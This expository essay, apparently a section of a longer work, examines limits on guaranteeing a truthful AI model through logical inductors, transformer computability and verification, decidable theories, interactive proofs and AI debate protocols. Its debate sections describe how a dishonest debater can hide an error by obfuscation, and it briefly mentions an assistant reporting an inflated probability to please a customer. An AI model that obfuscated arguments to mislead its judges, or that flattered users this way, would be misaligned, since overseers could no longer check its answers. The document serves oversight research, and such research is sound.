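Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents pays $5. At least one of the sentences must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

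A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. We work out these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares in every way that is still compatible with the published theorems. The logical induction criterion is then:

*No trader whose strategy a program can compute efficiently exploits the market.*

"Efficiently" means that the time needed to work out the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets the criterion a logical inductor, and they give a program that produces one. The program simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single trader. It then sets prices that this trader cannot exploit.

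This does not conflict with the proof by Mercier and colleagues that no program can compute suitable probabilities, because the prices on any one day need not be coherent. On day 17 the market might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent, although "A and B" cannot be more probable than B. As the days pass, the prices approach coherent final values, but the program can never compute those values.

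### Traders who cannot react abruptly

A market must also price paradoxical sentences, such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A trader can profit at any price by buying the sentence below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more. At 49.99 cents the sentence is true, so the trader receives a dollar. At 50 cents it is false, so the trader keeps the 50 cents and pays nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring orders to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader could buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51 cents, but between those prices its order would have to pass through every amount in between, including zero. The market can settle at a price where the order is zero, such as 50 cents. In effect, traders see prices only with limited precision.

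They prove that if there is such a sentence for every day, its price on the day in question approaches 50 cents. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents. A program can compute afterwards whether the price was just below or just above the threshold, but no efficient trader can predict this well enough to make unlimited money. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The friend will scan your brain then to check. As soon as you become confident either way, you have a reason to change your mind.

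The 2013 system and the market handle the paradox in much the same way, with a value at the threshold and some imprecision about it, but only the market's values come from a program.

### What the prices get right

A logical inductor can recognize patterns long before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and Peano arithmetic can prove this only one input at a time. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take billions of days. When no efficient trader can find a pattern in a series of statements, the price approaches the fraction of them that are true. If the digits of π that are too far out to calculate are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

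The prices are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Suppose a series of sentences that the theory can prove or disprove includes infinitely many priced at about 80 cents on their respective days. If the share of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. This is a property of long series of sentences, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan define calibration for each program separately.

The share of true sentences may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are equivalent to the same unpredictable fact. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but it looks far too low after a block of a billion true sentences, and a later block of false ones can make it look far too high. In such cases Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee only that the share keeps coming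 back to the right value.

For an independent sentence, the price never approaches $0 or $1. Suppose it did fall towards $0. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on shares when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on more when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader could never lose more than the dollar, but would collect more and more shares, each of which might be worth $1 because no theorem rules the sentence out. The possible gains would be unlimited, so the market would not meet the criterion. The minimum distance from $0 and $1 is larger for simple sentences than for complicated ones.

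The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a sentence of this kind. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows with n, the market's price on day n for "no proof within this limit leads to a contradiction" approaches $1. Yet the price of the general statement that no contradiction exists stays below $1 by at least a fixed amount forever, and need not be high. The rule about ever longer lists of cases would have made the market certain of the general statement, but no program can approach probabilities that obey that rule.

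Finally, a logical inductor can trust its later prices to some extent. Its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects the sentence to have later. Roughly, on the assumption that A's later price will be above 95 cents, it gives A a probability of at least about 95%. This is more trust than Löb's theorem allows a theory to place in its own proofs.

Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Let A be "my price next week will be below 50 cents". Given a price of 50 cents or more next week, A is false, so the market's conditional probability for it is close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with a smooth version of "above 95 cents", so that it does not require the market to trust a later price that is bound to be wrong.

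### A guarantee without a date

All these results describe what happens eventually. "Approaches $1" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. That day may be arbitrarily late.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set every price on the 23rd day to zero. The same holds if we ruin the prices for the first trillion days, as long as the later ones stay as they were. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its assistant meets the criterion even if every answer its current customers ever receive is nonsense. The program Garrabrant and colleagues describe need not behave so badly, but they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes resources and the known bounds on how fast it converges are poor.

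Mercier and colleagues make a related complaint about probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. At any time, we do not know whether the current value is close to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they can often say how quickly errors shrink. A pollster who interviews a thousand randomly chosen voters can give a margin of about three percentage points. Mercier and colleagues argue that without such a bound on the error, a near miss is no better than a wide one.

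### What "70%" asserts

If the theory can prove or refute a sentence, we can eventually compare a probability of, say, 70% with the outcome, and check calibration across many such sentences. The calibration results do not apply to a sentence that is independent of the theory, because the theory never settles it. A stronger theory may do so. For example, ZF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so anyone who accepts ZF can judge a low probability for that sentence to be a poor estimate.

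Without a stronger theory, the final price of an independent sentence describes how the market weights the ways of completing the theory. A price of 70 cents for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" means that complete theories containing this sentence have 70% of the weight. The other 30% belongs to theories that contain "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". These are consistent but wrong about the whole numbers. A user would probably take "70%" to mean a 30% chance that somebody will one day find a contradiction. The user would be badly misled, because the same market's probability of finding one within any particular computable limit is close to zero.

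Whether "70%" is truthful therefore depends on what the assistant means by it:

| Meaning of "A, 70%" | When the statement is true |
|---|---|
| A has a 70% chance of turning out true, as a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads | Never, if A is a sentence of arithmetic, which is already true or false |
| About 70% of the sentences to which I give this number are true | When the assistant's record bears it out |
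| My probability for A is 70% | When that is the assistant's probability |

On the last reading, a sincere "70%" is both honest and truthful even if A is false, because it correctly reports the assistant's own probability. An assistant that says "70%" to please a customer when its probability is 40% is neither honest nor truthful. An assistant can still be honest without being truthful if it is mistaken about its own probability and sincerely reports the wrong number. For sentences like G, the assistant should also avoid claiming too much precision. It can be certain that its probability is between 49% and 51%, but not that it is exactly 50%.

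However, an assistant can easily be truthful in this way without being useful. If it really gives every sentence a probability of 50% and always reports that, it never says anything false about itself, but it is as useless as an assistant that always answers "I don't know". Its probabilities are useful only if they differ between true and false sentences, and a user can check that only where answers eventually become available.

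The assistant also gives up its guarantee if it asserts sentences outright because they are highly probable. Cieśliński and colleagues stress that even a proof that a sentence has probability 1 is not a compelling reason to think it true. A rule such as "assert A whenever its probability is above 99%" may keep errors rare on familiar questions, but it doesn't rule them out.

For some independent sentences, the assistant can give a more informative answer than a probability. A logical inductor based on ZF would settle on a price strictly between $0 and $1 for the claim that the 215-state machine eventually stops, and a user would learn very little from that. The assistant could instead say that the machine runs forever if ZF is consistent.

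## Do limits on time, length and subject remove the obstacle?

Turing's theorem concerns programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. A deployed assistant has limited memory, reads and writes a limited amount of text, and then stops, so an auditor could in principle give it every possible question and look at every answer.

### Checking every input

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, accepts prompts of 1,000 tokens, always picks the most probable next token, and ends each reply after at most 1,000 more. The number of possible prompts is

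50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

If prompt length and running time are limited, a program can run the model on every possible prompt, so any question about what this model outputs is decidable. For example, the program could check whether the model ever recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a checker that must work for every program.

But no one could ever finish the check. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10¹¹⁶ prompts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest designing systems so that a full check takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, not 2 to the power of a million. Checking the 1,000-token prompts would take about 2 to the power of 15,610 runs, far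 more than 2⁸⁰. They add that for some networks, an auditor could save work by dividing the inputs into regions where the output follows a single linear formula, then checking each region instead of each input.

Running the model also shows only its output, not whether that output is correct. "Does Antihydra ever stop?" fits into 1,000 tokens, even with a full description of the machine. A table of correct answers to the finitely many prompts exists, but nobody has it. A useful limit must also restrict what the questions are about, as in "Does Antihydra stop within a billion steps?"

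### The time hierarchy theorem

A diagonal argument still works on questions with a time limit, but it now proves that some answers are expensive. Suppose a program called Shortcut can tell, for any program P and any large time limit T, whether P stops within T steps when given its own text. Suppose also that Shortcut itself never needs more than half of T steps. We could then write another program, Sprinter:

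1. Sprinter receives the text of a program P, which is n characters long.
2. It uses Shortcut to find out whether P stops within 2ⁿ steps when given its own text.
3. If Shortcut answers "yes", Sprinter loops forever. If Shortcut answers "no", Sprinter stops.

When Sprinter runs on its own text, a "yes" from Shortcut makes it run forever, and a "no" makes it stop soon after half the time limit. Shortcut is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A correct predictor therefore needs more than 2ⁿ/2 steps for some programs of n characters. Adding meaningless comments makes Sprinter longer, and each extra character doubles the limit. At 1,000 characters, the limit is about 10³⁰¹ steps.

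Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It states that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. For example, no program can solve certain problems within n² steps for every question of length n, but some program can solve them within about n³. The minimum running time in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* comes from a similar argument about systems that may abstain.

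Unlike the halting problem, Sprinter's question can be answered by running the program for 2ⁿ steps. But an assistant with a day to answer cannot do that for long programs. On some of these questions it has to abstain or risk an error, just as it would if they were undecidable.

### When is a language model a general computer?

Almost all of today's chatbots use a type of network called a transformer. Many papers prove that transformers are "Turing-complete", meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that these proofs often describe a series of transformers, with larger ones for longer inputs. A company deploys one transformer, with fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

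Such a model is not a general computer by itself. If it picks tokens without randomness, its next token depends only on the tokens in its window. There are finitely many ways to fill the window, so a model that never stops must eventually fill it the same way twice and then repeat itself. We can find out whether the model stops by running it until it stops or the window's contents repeat.

What a deployed system can do with longer texts depends on the software around the model. Cui and colleagues compare three designs:

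| What the system does with text that exceeds the window | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | Only what a machine can do with a fixed amount of memory |
| Reads from the front of the text, drops the first token and adds the new one at the end | What a machine can do with memory proportional to the length of the input |
| Lets the model run programs in a language such as Python | Anything computable |

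Coding assistants such as Claude Code use the first design when they compress a long session. A system with a fixed amount of memory cannot always tell whether a text contains as many 0s as 1s, because the count can grow too large to store. In the last row, the computational power comes from the tool, so the quality of the transformer makes no difference.

A transformer can also become a general computer if its window grows. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) prove that a network of fixed size and precision can simulate any given Turing machine if its window is long enough. The window works like a queue that holds the contents of the machine's tape. Its required length depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long it takes. This helps with puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, because a solver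 may need a huge number of moves but has to remember only the current position.

Li and Wang simplify the way a transformer weighs its input, but *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for softmax, the weighting that real models use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine up to a limit of t steps. Its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of t, so doubling the number of steps adds only a fixed amount to each.

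Whether Turing's theorem applies to a product therefore depends largely on its operator. A chatbot that can run programs with no limit on time or memory is a general computer. Once the operator limits both, anyone can in principle find out how the chatbot responds to a given prompt.

### Verifying transformers

An auditor usually wants to know how a model behaves on all prompts, and that can be undecidable even if the model finishes on every one. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text once and then accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They ask whether a program can determine, for any such transformer, whether there is a text it accepts. An auditor could use such a program to check whether a fact-checking model ever approves a forbidden statement.

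The proof by Sälzer and colleagues uses puzzles in which square tiles may lie next to each other only in certain combinations. Each row of tiles can represent a snapshot of a Turing machine, and the rules can force the next row to represent the next snapshot. A finished tiling is a record of a run that stops. They write the tiles as a text, row by row, and construct a transformer that accepts only correct tilings. Its first two layers work out the row and column of each tile, and the next layer compares the tile with its neighbors. The transformer accepts some text exactly when the Turing machine stops, so no program can always tell whether a transformer accepts any text.

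The number of possible texts has to be unlimited for this argument. Different limits have different effects:

| Limit | Can a program always find out whether the transformer accepts some text? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length | No | – |
| The text has at most n tokens | Yes | Checking a suggested text is quick, but known ways of finding one take exponential time |
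| Precision is fixed | Yes | At least exponential time |

With fixed precision, the transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Any very long text it accepts must therefore contain passages we can cut without making the transformer reject it. So if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one below a certain length, and a program can find out whether it does by trying every text up to that length.

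That length can be enormous. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. They construct a transformer for each n. Its size grows like a fixed power of n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸. Testing such a transformer on shorter texts would suggest that it rejects everything. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that checking whether two of these transformers accept the same texts requires memory that grows exponentially with their size.

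A text of 10³⁰⁸ symbols would never fit into a real context window, so the relevant case for an auditor is verification with a limit on length. That is still hard in general, but the hardness results describe worst cases, using transformers designed to check tilings or count to huge numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformers that cannot count so high and may be easier to verify. Engineers already have practical tools for verifying simpler neural networks, but these tools still largely cannot verify transformers.

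### Subjects in which every question has a method

A developer can also limit the subject. In each of the following subjects, a program can answer every question correctly, however long the question is:

| Subject | Example question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, which combines statements with "and", "or" and "not" | The alarm rings only if a door or a window is open. It is ringing and the doors are closed. Is a window open? | Known methods take exponential time |
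| Whole numbers with addition | Can we pay every amount from 8 cents up with 3-cent and 5-cent coins? | At least doubly exponential time |
| Real numbers with addition and multiplication | Do the three altitudes of every triangle meet at one point? | At least exponential time, and doubly exponential with known methods |
| A finite database | Is any patient taking two drugs that the hospital's list forbids together? | For a fixed question, a fixed power of the number of records |

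In propositional logic, a program can try every combination of true and false for the basic statements. Thirty basic statements have about a billion combinations, and each additional one doubles the number. Modern solvers avoid most of this work on many practical problems, some of which have millions of basic statements.

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger published a method for deciding whether statements about whole numbers and addition are true. It removes the phrases "there is" and "for every" one at a time. Take the statement "there is a y such that y + y lies strictly between x and x + 2". The only whole number strictly between x and x + 2 is x + 1, so the statement means that x + 1 is even, and therefore that x is odd. Once all such phrases are gone, only facts about particular numbers remain. The method can be slow because the intermediate statements can become extremely long. In 1974 Michael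 Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every method takes doubly exponential time on some questions, with the number of steps growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the question.

Tarski found a similar method for the real numbers. For example, "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "b² − 4c is not negative". Coordinates turn questions about points, lines and circles into questions about real numbers, so Tarski's method covers much of school geometry too.

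Gumbau Mezquita uses Tarski's result to contrast general AI with narrow AI systems based on decidable theories, for which "tractable universal certification is possible". But a decidable question can still be intractable. Although Tarski's theorem guarantees an eventual answer, the known methods can take far too long even on fairly short questions.

A program can answer some database questions quickly. For example, it can find forbidden combinations among 10,000 prescriptions by comparing about 50 million pairs. The work grows rapidly as the question gets longer, because each additional "for every" or "there is" can multiply it by the number of records. The method also works for only one database at a time, since by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no program can decide, for every question, whether the answer is "yes" in all possible databases.

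### Multiplication brings undecidability back

Whole-number arithmetic with only addition can express "three times x" as x + x + x, but it cannot express "x times y". Every set of numbers it can define eventually follows a repeating pattern, as the even numbers do. Multiplication would let it define the square numbers, which never follow such a pattern because the gaps between them keep growing.

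With multiplication, we can store a list in two numbers. For example, 612 and 6 can represent the list 3, 1, 4. We use 6 to produce the divisors 1 × 6 + 1 = 7, 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 and 3 × 6 + 1 = 19. Dividing 612 by each of these leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 4, in that order. Gödel showed that every finite list can be stored this way.

Such a list can record a program's run, so arithmetic with multiplication can express "program P stops", and Turing's theorem applies again. Addition and squaring are enough for this, because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy lets us define multiplication from them. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can always tell whether a polynomial equation, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, has a solution in whole numbers.

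If we allow real numbers as solutions, we can answer the same kind of question with Tarski's method. Real numbers have multiplication too, but no formula built from addition and multiplication picks out exactly the whole numbers. Without such a formula, we cannot use whole numbers to encode the steps of a program.

An assistant limited to questions about whole numbers and addition could therefore promise to answer every question correctly, given enough time. If its developer also allowed questions about squares, it could still promise never to assert a falsehood, but it would have to leave some questions unanswered.

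### How a weak checker can test a strong system

Even when a powerful system has the resources to find an answer, its user may not be able to repeat the work. A formal proof would let the user check the answer, but the shortest proof may be too long to read. In an interactive proof, the user instead checks the answer by asking the system, called the prover, a series of partly random questions.

Suppose a formula f has 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. The prover claims that adding up the values of f for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, gives a total of S. To keep the numbers manageable, both sides use remainders on division by a large prime. The checker can test the claim in 100 rounds:

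1. The prover sends a polynomial g(x), which should be the sum over the other 99 variables when the first variable is x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = S.
2. The checker picks a random number r. The prover now has to defend g(r) as the total for the other 99 variables when the first one is r.
3. They repeat this for each variable. At the end, every variable has a random value, and the checker calculates f for those values and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

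If S is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass step 1. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so if the checker picks r at random from a billion billion numbers, the prover will almost certainly have to defend another false total in the next round. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the checker accepts the wrong S is at most 300 in a billion billion.

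We can choose f so that S counts the combinations that make a statement of propositional logic true. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this technique to every question that a program can answer using memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, even if answering takes exponential time. This includes all questions about a finite database. The guarantee holds for any of these questions and any prover, however clever or dishonest, and the checker sets the probability of error. However, the honest prover may need enormous computing power.

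The last step requires the checker to calculate f for values other than 0 and 1, which is impossible if f depends on human judgment. People can judge whether a sentence is misleading, but nobody can judge a point 37% of the way between two sentences. Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult a source whose inner workings the checker cannot examine, such as a human expert or the web.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a proof by other researchers that no single-prover method works for all such computations. If the result depends on all of a million human judgments being correct, the checker has to verify all million. The paper shows that a method does exist if changing a small share of the judgments would not change the result. If that share is 1%, the checker has to verify on the order of 100 judgments, even if the computation uses millions. The most efficient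 version protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues argue that a result based on human judgment should be this robust anyway, because people make mistakes.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges. They hoped the honest system could lead the judge to a single small claim that exposes the other's error.

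Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has about a million simple operations. One debater writes down the result of each operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation that is and three more to check its two inputs and its output. This works for any computation of that size, but the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

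*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires only a realistic amount of computing from the honest debater. In one of its examples, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning. She leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the review, as long as small changes in the raters' opinions have only a limited effect on its conclusion. But Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check.

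Alice would have less work to do if she split a claim into parts and expanded only the part that Bob challenges. However, she can then hide an error where neither of them can find it. Suppose she claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the ranges contains a factor. But he can't tell which, because no known method can find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time.

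*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He gives a probability for each part, and Alice scores only if she can show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the error is either. The theorem has three main conditions. Alice must be able to support true claims with arguments whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The paper's first version defined the condition on arguments incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became coauthors.

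Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the restriction to averages. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding one may be as low as one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob reject arguments that depend too heavily on a few parts.

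Alice then has to defend the chosen part in the same way, until the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. With five levels and a one in four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. About 4,700 debates, each with one human judgment, raise the chance to 99%. Checking the whole argument could take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that can only ask people for their judgments could do much better. For an argument this sensitive at every step, 99% reliability requires at least about 1,000 judgments.

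Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. But in the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob only has to calculate how sensitive the argument is and choose a part at random. He doesn't have to know which part is false, so an ordinary program could take his place.

These theorems fall short of guaranteeing a truthful assistant in two ways. They assume that humans judge the smallest claims correctly, so if the judges share a mistake, the debate will confirm it. They also show how well a debater can do with the right strategy, but not that training will produce a system that uses it.

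### The price of a guarantee

An assistant that answers only questions about a hospital's own records could answer every one of them in agreement with the records, but it could not say whether a new drug will help a patient. A geometry assistant that uses Tarski's method could answer every question about triangles and circles, but with a limit of ten seconds per question it would sometimes have to reply "I don't know". An assistant that defends its answers in debates could cover subjects without exact rules, but it would need thousands of human judgments for a difficult answer and could promise only that careful judges would probably agree with it. A company could keep any of these promises, though each covers less or requires more work than "always truthful" suggests.
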